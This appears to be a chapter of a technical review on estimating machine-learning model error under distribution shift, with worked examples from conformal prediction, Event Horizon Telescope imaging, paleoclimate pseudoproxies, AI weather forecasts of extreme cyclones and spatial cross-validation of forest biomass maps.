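Reweighted source inputs can have the same average as the target inputs without sharing any values with them. For example, both averages are zero if half the reweighted source inputs are at −1 and half at +1, while half the target inputs are at −2 and half at +2. EPA therefore divides each feature and the model's predictions into ten ranges each, and matches the share of cases in each range. This can still miss a change in how features combine. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent in S, each with a 50% chance of "yes", but always equal in T. The model's prediction depends only on the first feature, and the model errs on 40% of cases where both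 are "yes" and on no others. Its error is 10% on S and 20% on T, but every share already matches, so EPA would leave the weights equal and estimate 10%.

Amoukou and colleagues tested EPA on tabular data. They created 292 shifts by splitting three datasets on one feature at a time, and kept a tenth of the target-type cases in the source so that the two would overlap. They also used US census data from different states and years to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared EPA with four other weighting methods, one of which was too slow for the census data. On census shifts that raised the model's error by 24 to 34 points, EPA's estimate was off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16.7 points for weights from a classifier trained to tell source from target.

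In the 292 constructed shifts, EPA detected 77% of those that raised the error and gave false alarms for 6% of those that didn't. The classifier-based weights detected 76% and gave false alarms for 17%. On the census data, EPA detected 98% of the shifts, but all of them raised the error by at least four points, so false alarms were impossible.

EPA relies on the assumption that some model does well on both S and T, which is the small-λ requirement of the older theorems. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that no reweighting method can be expected to work if source and target are incompatible.

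### Changed people or broken records

A model's inputs can change because the world has changed or because the software that records them has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity falls when people listen less, and more of them then leave. It also falls when the software fails to match users to their listening records and enters zeros, but this doesn't make anyone more likely to leave.

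Importance weighting treats both cases as a change in the mix of people. Optimal transport instead pairs each new case with a labelled old one and uses the old case's label, which in effect assumes that the records changed and the outcomes didn't. Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who left with the share of actual leavers the model identified. When behavior changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When the records broke, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. Someone who saw only the drop in recorded activity would not know which estimate to trust.

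Their own method uses the software's logs to find out what broke. If ages are missing for 60% of current users, it deletes 60% of the ages in an old labelled dataset and fills the gaps the way the live system does. It then reweights the old cases to match the current population on features the fault didn't affect, runs the model on them and scores its predictions against the old labels.

The experiments used twelve public tabular datasets and data on churn (customers leaving), taxi trips and loan defaults, all with faults added. When data were missing, the method's estimates of accuracy on the twelve datasets were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting, 5.8 for optimal transport and 3.4 for assuming that nothing had changed. On the churn data, the errors were 3.0, 4.9, 6.3 and 13.5 points, in the same order. When data were missing from the loan records, however,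 assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score than the method did.

The method assumes that engineers have identified each fault and logged enough to reproduce it, and that people who match on the unaffected features still behave as before. The first assumption held in the main experiments because the researchers had introduced the faults themselves. When they left some faults unidentified, the estimates got worse. They did not test the method on a real incident.

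### An alarm about inputs is not a measure of error

Many monitoring systems check only whether inputs have changed. They compare a recent batch with an older one and raise an alarm if the difference is too large to be chance. With enough data, even a harmless difference triggers the alarm. Suppose the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 11%. In the earlier example, that change raises the error only from 7.5% to 7.75%, but with 10,000 photographs in each batch, a standard test at the 5% level would usually detect the change.

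Leest and colleagues followed the churn model through twelve weeks of data, adding five faults to the changes already present. Labels arrived 37 days late. In week 6, the link to user profiles failed for a substantial share of subscribers and triggered an alarm, but repairing it would have gained little. As a warning of serious harm to the model, it was a false alarm. (In week 12, updating an increasingly stale record of listening activity would even have lowered the F1 score.)

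In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply as the rate of leaving nearly doubled from the week before, but the new method's estimate did not show the fall. The fall also occurred without the added faults, so they did not cause it, and the researchers did not establish what did. Because labels arrived 37 days late, a company relying on the estimate would not have learned of the problem for more than five weeks.

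Alarms about individual inputs have a similar limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A monitor may flag a Chinese sign as unfamiliar, since it lies outside the conditions the detector was designed for. But the detector may also have failed to learn a European sign that was in its training data. A monitor that flags only unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag that sign, even though the detector gets it wrong.

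### Prediction sets that must work for every class

A developer can have the model return a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, instead of estimating an error rate. Conformal prediction does this by scoring how badly each label fits the model's output. The developer scores the correct labels in some labelled cases and uses those scores to set a threshold. The set for a new case includes every label that scores at or below the threshold.

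Suppose the threshold is the highest score among nine labelled cases. If a tenth case is exchangeable with them, its score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it has at most a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the threshold. The probability that the set contains the correct label, called coverage, is therefore at least 90%.

Prediction sets with 90% coverage on average can still fail completely for some cases. To avoid this, developers can require 90% coverage for each class separately, such as each activity a monitor has to recognise. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that, when any shift is possible, labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to achieve this per-class coverage without needlessly large sets. Like the earlier impossibility theorems, the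 proof compares two worlds that look the same to the developer.

Suppose a monitor has to recognise falls, and in 20% of target recordings the camera angle makes a fall look unlike those in training. In the first case, nobody falls in those recordings, and falls make up 8% of all recordings. In the second, people also fall in a random half of the odd-angle recordings, which brings the total to 18%. To cover 90% of falls in the second case, the monitor can miss falls in at most 1.8% of all recordings, so it must include "fall" in at least 82% of the prediction sets for the odd angle. It can't distinguish the two cases, even with more unlabelled recordings, so it must do the same in the first. At least 16% of all its sets then contain "fall" for odd-angle recordings in which nobody falls.

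The theorem rules out coverage guarantees only for efficient sets, because a rule that returns every label always covers every class. It also allows guarantees that assume covariate shift, label shift or another stated link between S and T.

Han and colleagues also measured coverage under several real shifts. When new people performed the 60 human activities in one dataset, prediction sets designed for 90% coverage reached 88% on average but only 74% for the weakest tenth of activities. Setting a separate threshold for each activity from source labels raised the latter to 81%. On a different dataset with another sensor, average coverage was 50% and coverage for the worst class was zero, with or without separate thresholds. When a classifier of 345 kinds of object moved from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds raised coverage for the worst class but lowered it for the weakest tenth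 from 87% to 78%, and the average set grew from 5 labels to 14.

### What a few target labels buy

Han and colleagues also calculate how many target labels would solve the problem. If the threshold for a class is the highest of m scores, it is too low only if all m scores fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.9^m. For all 60 classes to succeed with 95% confidence, their procedure allows each class a failure probability of 0.05/120, about 0.04%. Meeting that limit takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer, the procedure has to include it in every prediction set.

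At 79 labels per class, the sets were still 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary conformal thresholds, which used the same labels but lack the joint guarantee. At 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large. As with a test score, halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. A very small target sample can be worse than none, because ordinary thresholds from 19 target labels per class gave the weakest activities less coverage than thresholds from the source data. Matching the coverage of the source thresholds took about 42 target labels per class.

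Rare classes force developers to label more cases, since they usually can't choose a case's class before labelling it. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues set a quota of 91 labels per class and drew 31,395 cases at random, enough to fill every quota if the classes had been evenly represented. When some classes were ten times as common as others, an average of 59% of the classes lacked a usable threshold.

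Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use part of a small labelled target sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model will be right about a given case. They use the rest to set the thresholds. Because these labels come from T, the guarantee of 90% average coverage needs no assumption about how T differs from S. It does require future cases to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, so it no longer holds if the target shifts again.

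The researchers tested the method on tumour slides like those in WILDS, using 200 to 2,000 target labels. In the target data, 90% of the patches came from the training hospital and 10% from another. All the methods compared reached 90% coverage on average. On patches where the old model was unreliable, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of 90%, while the audited versions did better with sets of about the same size. Retraining the old model on the new labels produced needlessly large sets. Results were similar on small photographs when a tenth of them had severely reduced contrast. However, the researchers used another 5,000 labelled target cases to identify the unreliable ones, so a hospital with only 200 labels could not check the improvement this way.

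One version of the method also gives a guarantee for the unreliable cases, but it weakens quickly if the audit model makes mistakes. If those cases are 10% of the total and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to

90% − 1.1 × (2% / 10%) = 68%.

Zhou and colleagues name this dependence on the audit model as the main limitation, especially when there are very few labels to train it.

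### Labels that arrive one after another

When labels keep arriving, a forecaster can adjust the sets after each one. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a simple way to do this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Let α be the intended miss rate, say 0.1, and let α_t be the level used to build the set in round t. A lower level gives a larger set. After each label arrives, the level changes to

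α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a step of 0.005, each hit raises the level by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

If the level drops below zero, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change over T rounds is γ times the difference between the intended number of misses and the actual number, which gives

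|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ · T).

With a starting level of 0.1, a step of 0.005 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.905/50 ≈ 0.018, so the average miss rate is between about 8% and 12%. The argument doesn't use any property of the data, so the guarantee holds even if definitions change or an opponent chooses every case. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that exchangeability isn't necessary because the updates depend only on the sequence of hits and misses.

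The guarantee is also weak. After 1,000 rounds the bound is 0.18, and after 100 it is greater than 1, so it excludes nothing. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets vary more between rounds. The guarantee also covers only the average, so all the misses could fall on one kind of patient. A forecaster who gave every possible answer in nine rounds out of every ten and no answer in the tenth would have a miss rate of exactly 10% without using any information about the cases.

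Gibbs and Candès addressed shorter periods in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Their earlier bound for such periods required a known shift size, data from a particular kind of random process, and a fixed model, none of which they consider reasonable to expect in practice. The newer method drops these conditions, but converting its bound into one on coverage still requires that small changes in the level cause only small changes in coverage.

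The guarantee also does not limit the width of the sets. If a model becomes useless, the rule can meet the guarantee only by including more answers in them.

Late labels slow down the correction. The hospital in the earlier example predicts five-year survival for one patient a day, so its level stays at 0.1 for the first five years, however often the sets miss. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that a guarantee of this type still holds if each update happens when its label arrives, but some of its constants grow in proportion to the longest delay. By the same reasoning, the hospital's bound after 10,000 predictions, or 27 years, would be about 0.17 instead of 0.018.

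Another solution is to run separate copies of an algorithm in rotation, as with meta-induction. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this with a stricter rule that the share of misses may never exceed the goal. With a goal of one in ten, no copy may miss before its tenth turn. Each of the hospital's 1,826 copies would get one turn every five years, so for the first 45 years every prediction set would have to include both survival and death.

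Some labels never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems that can't track every pending prediction and must choose which to follow. The rule adapts only to the cases whose results it receives. If a hospital records outcomes only for the patients it treats, the prediction sets may have the intended miss rate for those patients but a very different one for everyone else.

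## Reconstruction tests for black holes, past climates and unseen extremes

Unlike forecasters whose labels come late, researchers who reconstruct a black hole or the climate of the year 1200 never learn how wrong they were. They therefore test their methods on stand-ins for the truth, usually simulations, where they know the right answer and can withhold it from the method.

Reconstruction methods need such tests because the real data fit many answers. Suppose a strip of sky has four cells with brightness a, b, c and d, and an instrument measures only the total, the difference a − c and the difference b − d. If the total is 6 and both differences are zero, the strip could be (2, 1, 2, 1), (1, 2, 1, 2), (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) or (3, 0, 3, 0), among others. A fourth measurement, a − b + c − d, would determine which is correct. Without it, someone who prefers smooth images will choose the third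 strip, and someone who expects dark gaps between bright spots will choose the fourth or its mirror image.

Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, and the preference that selects one answer is called a prior. In the reconstructions that Spelda and Stritecky discuss, a machine-learning model learns its prior from simulations or local data.

### What the telescopes measured

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a network of radio observatories that record the same source at the same time. On four days in April 2017, seven stations at five sites in Chile, Mexico, Arizona, Hawaii and Spain observed M87*, the suspected black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) describes how the collaboration turned the recordings into an image.

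Each pair of stations measures one component of the image's Fourier transform:

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy.

I is the brightness at each point of the sky, and (u, v) is the separation of the two stations as seen from M87, measured in wavelengths. Distant pairs respond to fine detail and close pairs to broad shapes. Five sites make ten pairs at any moment. The Earth's rotation changes each pair's separation, which adds components, but large gaps remain.

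The atmosphere and the equipment also disturb the signal at each site. If site i adds an error φᵢ to the phase, the measured phase for sites i and j is the true phase plus φᵢ − φⱼ. Adding the phases around a triangle of sites removes the errors, because

(φ₁ − φ₂) + (φ₂ − φ₃) + (φ₃ − φ₁) = 0.

This protection costs information, since ten phases yield only six independent triangle sums.

The array could resolve details as small as about 25 microarcseconds (a microarcsecond is one 3.6-billionth of a degree). A field of view 100 microarcseconds wide can therefore contain at most about (100/25)² = 16 independent pieces of information, however many pixels the published picture has.

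The signal gives some evidence about the source's shape before anyone makes an image. It almost vanishes at separations of about 3.4 and 8.3 billion wavelengths. For a thin ring of diameter d, the formula above puts the first two zeros where π · d · u equals 2.40 and 5.52, so the two dips imply diameters of about 46 and 44 microarcseconds. A uniform disk would have to be 74 microarcseconds wide to explain the first dip and 55 to explain the second. The ring therefore fits better than the disk, though a more complicated source could produce the same dips.

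### Blind teams and invented sources

The collaboration used two families of imaging methods. CLEAN, the older one, builds an image out of bright points. The newer methods search for the image I that minimises

J(I) = Σ α · χ²(I) − Σ β · S(I),

where each χ² measures how badly the image fits one type of data, each S rewards a property such as smoothness, and the weights α and β set the balance between them. If the β weights are too large, the image looks as the astronomer expected but no longer fits the measurements.

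Katherine Bouman and colleagues had proposed a learned version of S in 2016. Their method learned which small patches of pixels are common in a collection of pictures and favoured images made of such patches. They trained it separately on everyday photographs, astronomical pictures and simulated black holes, and the three versions gave similar reconstructions. A feature that appears with all three priors probably comes from the data, unless all three collections share the property that produced it. The 2019 images of M87* were made with other software, which used hand-written rewards for properties such as smoothness instead of learned patches.

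In the first stage, four teams made images without seeing each other's work. All four found a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, brighter in the south. Keeping the teams apart stopped them from copying each other, but they all used the same measurements, so comparing their images could not reveal a fault in the data.

The second stage replaced the teams' judgement with a search. The astronomers invented four sources (a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of blobs) and computed what the EHT would have recorded from each. Then they ran three imaging programs on these synthetic recordings with many settings and kept the settings whose images were close enough to the invented sources. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, a 2024 philosophical study, reports that 30 of 1,008 settings survived for DIFMAP, 1,572 of 37,500 for eht-imaging and 529 of 10,800 for SMILI, or 3% to 5%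 for each program. With the surviving settings, all three programs again produced a ring from the real data.

The filled disk is the most useful of the four invented sources, because settings that put a hole in the middle of every image would have failed on it and been dropped. But four sources are a small sample of what a galaxy's centre could look like. The selection shows that the settings work for objects like these four, and using them on M87* assumes that it resembles those objects in the ways that affect the reconstruction.

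There was less agreement about the collaboration's later target, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that the blind teams were not comfortable submitting a single image, so the organisers let each team submit three images or movies.

Learned reconstructions have since relied more heavily on simulation. In 2023 Lia Medeiros and colleagues published PRIMO, which learned the main patterns of variation in about 30,000 simulated images of gas around black holes and rebuilt the image of M87* from them. The ring had the same diameter as before but was at most half as thick. If M87* is the kind of black hole that was simulated, PRIMO has recovered detail that the telescopes missed, but the method is poorly suited to revealing that M87* is something else, because it builds every image from patterns in simulated black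 holes.

### The disputed ring

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reanalysed the public data and produced a different image, with a bright core, a knot beside it and further features along M87's known jet. They argue that the ring is an artifact, because the array recorded no components at the spacing that corresponds to the ring's diameter and the collaboration's programs allowed light only within a very narrow field of view. They say this combination can create a ring of about 40 microarcseconds whatever the source looks like.

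The second complaint has some support in the collaboration's own paper, where the team warns that restricting the field of view incorrectly can produce false structure. The collaboration nevertheless replied bluntly to the reanalysis, writing that four independent analyses had also found the ring and that the new one rested on "a flawed understanding" of its data and methods (quoted in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"*, 2022). Miyoshi and colleagues answered that they could hardly have misunderstood the procedure, because both sides got similar images when they began their calculations from a ring.

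Four further analyses of the same recordings test the software but cannot show what the missing components would have been. The synthetic sources are better evidence against the claim that the array turns any source into a ring, because the surviving settings recovered a disk and a pair of blobs from recordings with the same gaps. The programs might still turn a core with knots and an extended jet into a ring. Running the collaboration's programs on simulated recordings of Miyoshi's image would test this directly.

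New observations help more than new analyses in judging whether the ring is real. In 2024 the collaboration published an image from April 2018, after a telescope in Greenland had joined the array and filled some of the gaps. The ring had about the same diameter as before, and its brightest part had moved by about 30 degrees. Images published in 2025, which included data from 2021, again showed a ring of the same size, but the pattern of polarised light had changed direction. An artifact of particular gaps should change when the gaps do, so these results favour a real ring, although most of the stations were the same each time.

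In 2023, Ru-Sen Lu and colleagues reported an image made with a different array at a longer wavelength, 3.5 millimetres instead of 1.3. It shows a ring about 50% larger, along with the base of the jet. Both sides can cite this image as support. In a 2024 follow-up, Miyoshi compares it with his own image, which he describes as a core with two knots and a wider area of light along the jet. He stresses the three bright ridges of jet that emerge from the core in Lu's image. The collaboration still has the stronger case, because the ring has now appeared in different years and with different arrays.

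### Simulated trees in a simulated past

Trees near the cold edge of their range grow more in warm summers, so their rings preserve a rough record of temperature. Researchers fit a relation between the rings and thermometer readings from the past century or so, then use it to estimate earlier temperatures from older rings. Other records of this kind, called proxies, include corals and lake sediments. A sparse, noisy set of proxies fits many possible climates, just as the EHT's recordings fit many images.

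Researchers use pseudoproxy experiments to test methods of reconstructing past climates. They treat a climate model's simulation of the past thousand years as the truth. They take the simulated temperatures at the places where real trees grew and add noise until the series resemble tree-ring records. They fit the method using simulated temperatures from the last century only. The method then reconstructs the earlier centuries from the noisy records, and the researchers score the reconstruction against the simulation.

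A simple case shows what such an experiment can reveal. Suppose k records follow the same temperature, each with independent noise. The standard regression multiplies a departure in their average by

σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_N² / k),

where σ_T is the typical size of the temperature swings in the learning period and σ_N that of the noise. If the noise is twice as large as the swings and there are 20 records, the factor is 1/(1 + 4/20) ≈ 0.83, so a century that was 0.6 °C colder than the learning period comes out about 0.5 °C colder. With five records it comes out only 0.33 °C colder. In the learning period the errors average to zero, so the shrinkage is easy to miss there.

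In 2022 Zeguan Zhang, Eduardo Zorita and colleagues used pseudoproxies from two climate simulations to compare a neural network with two linear methods. The network was worse than the linear methods at recovering the size of past temperature swings, although the researchers had expected it to be better because it can learn nonlinear relationships and use the order of the years. All three methods underestimated the swings in average temperature more as the noise increased. The network had only a short training period, and the researchers note that the link between their pseudoproxies and temperature was probably close to linear. Adding noise to a temperature to make a pseudoproxy builds in that link, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on real trees with a more complicated response.

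Every reconstruction also assumes that proxies responded to climate in the past as they do today. In some northern forests, tree growth has followed temperature less closely since about the 1960s. If trees responded half as strongly now as they did in the year 1200, a method calibrated on modern trees would double the size of past temperature changes, so a cooling of 0.6 °C would appear as 1.2 °C. This is a concept shift, because the same tree ring corresponds to a different temperature in each period. A pseudoproxy experiment will not reveal it unless the researchers build such a change into their simulated trees.

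*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests an ocean emulator, a network that imitates a slower physics-based model, on simulated conditions of 6,000 years ago. The emulator reproduced the large-scale patterns, the seasons and the variability, but did poorly on interactions in the ocean's interior. Versions with a lower mean squared error, the usual measure, did not always reproduce the ancient climate better.

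This result should caution anyone who chooses between emulators by their ordinary scores. The test is also mild. The researchers chose this period partly because it doesn't push the emulator far beyond the values in its training data, and the reference is another simulation, not the real ocean of 6,000 years ago.

### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Researchers studying recent weather can withhold part of the observed record instead of simulating one. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each forecast as input for the next. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the record.

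The researchers took their data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They made five versions of the 1979–2015 data and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. Training each of the 25 networks took about a week on four graphics processors. The researchers then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this threshold corresponds roughly to Category 5 in ERA5.

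| Training data | Removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Strengthened, but somewhat too little |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, none with a strong tropical cyclone | Much the same as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, also a quarter | Barely fell below 980 hectopascals |
| None in the Western Pacific | Samples with such pressure there | Many Pacific storms well below 970 |
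| None in the North Atlantic | Samples with such pressure there | Many Atlantic storms well below 970 |

The random version shows that a smaller training set did not cause the failure. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the restricted training data, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts kept the storm's pressure above 980 hectopascals for five days, while nearly all 255 forecasts from the full version fell below 970 at some point. Someone relying on the restricted networks would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

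This did not show up in the ordinary scores. The restricted networks matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Overlap had failed for the storms that mattered most, which are too rare to affect an average.

The restricted networks had still seen low pressure in training, in deep storms outside the tropics. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean were more helpful, but the networks without strong Pacific storms still matched the full version on only 3 of 13 Pacific storms. The Atlantic result is a weaker test of transfer, because Atlantic storms accounted for only about 9% of the samples removed from the version without strong cyclones.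 A network that lost only those samples had still seen most of the world's strong cyclones.

The researchers tested one kind of extreme, and they used FourCastNet, which is older and needs less compute than the current leading models. They expected the result to apply to other models because those learn in a similar way.

### Borrowed storms

Some of the same researchers tested this on newer models in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026). In April 2024 a storm over Dubai dropped 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide. The highest value there in the training data was 33 millimetres, but two models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

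A model could do this by extrapolating from weaker storms in the same place or by applying what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To find out which, they capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres in GraphCast's training data and trained the model further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres. It still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly, and its global scores hardly changed.

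The result supports translocation, but the test capped rainfall instead of removing storms. The altered data pair strong flows of moist air with falsely low rainfall, which could teach a model that such flows never bring more than 30 millimetres, even if it could otherwise have extrapolated. The 2025 experiment avoided this problem by removing the strong cyclones from the data.

A model can also fail on events similar to those in its training data. Five storms from 2020–2023 brought around 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, less than the 126 millimetres from the strongest comparable storm in the training data. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres. The researchers partly attribute this to the tendency of neural networks to smooth out small-scale features.

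Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found supporting evidence in a much larger sample. They collected every value in 2018 and 2020 that broke a local record for its calendar month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. On average, GraphCast and most of the other AI models they tested predicted temperatures better than the leading physics-based model, but the physics-based model predicted the records better at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Many of those local records would be unremarkable somewhere else, so translocation evidently doesn't always work.

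Newer models that forecast a range of outcomes do better in some respects. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one of them, FGN, located about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025 better than the leading physics-based ensemble. It still underestimated peak winds, as did a second model, GenCast. Both were first trained on ERA5, which makes cyclones too weak, and their wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Better records therefore seem to correct part of the problem for familiar kinds of storm. Neither study withheld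 the strongest storms from training, so neither overturns the 2025 result.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained StormGen, a generator of hourly rainfall maps, on storms in southeast Texas after removing 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of length and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Their result was more hopeful. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. From a single hour of Harvey's rain, StormGen produced 64 continuations lasting 32 to 96 hours, a range that includes Harvey's 71 hours in the reference record.

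However, the researchers had told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, using a description based on the training data. A forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a storm will become extreme, and the restricted FourCastNet got this wrong. StormGen's result is evidence that a generator can supply plausible storms for testing flood defences, which is easier than warning a city about a particular storm.

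### Checks from outside the simulator

Failure in these tests predicts real performance more reliably than success does. A method that can't recover a climate from simulated trees with known, convenient noise is unlikely to recover one from real trees. Success shows that a method works if reality resembles the simulation, but the simulation can't be used to confirm that resemblance. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, warns that ground truth becomes self-referential when a model generates the labels as well as the data. The danger is greatest when one simulator supplies both the prior and the test, because a mistake in the simulator then improves the score of any method that repeats it.

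Withholding real storms avoids some of this, but ERA5 is partly the output of a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues say that they trained and tested within ERA5, where a pressure of 970 hectopascals counts as Category 5, although real Category 5 storms often have lower pressures.

Observations at another wavelength can separate some errors from real features. The detail that a pair of stations picks up depends on the distance between them divided by the wavelength. If the same stations observed M87* at 0.87 millimetres instead of 1.3, every gap in their coverage would move to a finer scale, and an artifact 40 microarcseconds wide should shrink to about 27. The black hole's shadow should stay the same size, because gravity bends light of all wavelengths equally. In 2024 EHT astronomers reported their first detections of distant galaxies at 0.87 millimetres. The comparison is harder at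 longer wavelengths, where glowing gas can hide the inner ring, which may be why the ring looks larger at 3.5 millimetres.

For past climates, the closest equivalent is a different kind of record. Heat from the surface seeps slowly into rock, so temperatures measured down a borehole contain a history of surface temperature over the past few centuries, though one too blurred to show individual years. A change in how trees grow would not affect these measurements. If boreholes and tree rings agree on a cold century, they are therefore less likely to share a mistake than two sets of tree rings that agree.

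Physical laws can check a reconstruction only as far as they make definite predictions. General relativity gives the size of a black hole's shadow from its mass and distance. Earlier estimates of M87*'s mass, from the motions of stars and gas, ranged from 3.3 to 6.2 billion solar masses, which implies a shadow between 19 and 38 microarcseconds across. The reconstructed ring, about 40 microarcseconds across, agrees with the upper end, but a ring of 20 or 30 would also have fit the earlier estimates.

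A cyclone offers a sharper test. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure must balance the forces on the circling wind:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V.

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. Cyclones in ERA5 obey this balance. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones. A forecaster who rejected every forecast that violated the balance would therefore have rejected the good forecasts of Hurricane Lee along with the bad ones.

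## Field studies of maps extended beyond the sampled places

Ecologists can't measure every hectare of a rainforest, so they measure the trees on small plots and use a model to estimate the rest. They train the model to predict the field measurements from variables that are available for the whole region, such as rainfall, elevation and the light that the canopy reflects to a satellite. The model then makes a prediction for every square on the map, the great majority of which contain no plot. A field crew could visit any one of those squares with enough time and money, so ecologists can check some of the predictions that they usually have to assume are accurate.

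### Neighbours in the test set

Ecologists usually score such a map by cross-validation. They divide the plots into groups called folds, often ten, and test the model on each fold after training it on the others. If they assign plots to folds at random, most test plots will have training plots close by.

Nearby plots tend to share their soil, climate and history, so their forests tend to be similar. This is called spatial autocorrelation. A random split therefore puts plots very similar to the training plots into the test set, and a model can score well by repeating the values it learned for each neighbourhood. This approach also works for map squares next to a plot, but not for squares 200 kilometres from the nearest one.

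Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured how much this matters for forest biomass, the mass of living trees above ground. Their data covered 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots from logging concessions in five central African countries. After averaging the plots into one-kilometre squares and removing unsuitable ones, they had 28,225 squares. Biomass was correlated between squares up to about 120 kilometres apart. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 36 satellite and environmental variables.

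| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths held out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 geographical clusters held out in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass. In the test on held-out clusters, the squared error was only about 11% lower than that of a model that ignored the satellite and environmental data.

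They also tested single squares after removing every training square within a chosen radius. R² was 0.50 with no gap, about 0.15 with a 50-kilometre gap and close to zero beyond 100 kilometres. They skipped test squares with conditions outside the range of the remaining training data, so extreme inputs can't explain the drop, although unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values might.

A second model, given only latitude and longitude, did about as well as the first at every distance. The satellite and environmental variables apparently helped the first model mainly by indicating location. They were enough to predict where a square was with a typical error of about 25 kilometres. Ploton and colleagues found a similar pattern in the data behind a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms), where the published R² was 0.86 and a model with only coordinates reached 0.80.

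The biomass result applies to one forest and one set of predictors. The satellite signal stops responding to biomass above roughly 100 tonnes per hectare, and biomass there averages almost 300, so other sensors might do better. But the gap between the two kinds of test also appears elsewhere. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Marvin Ludwig and colleagues in which replacing random folds with spatial ones lowered R² from 0.46 to 0.19 for nematodes and from 0.62 to 0.30 for a leaf trait.

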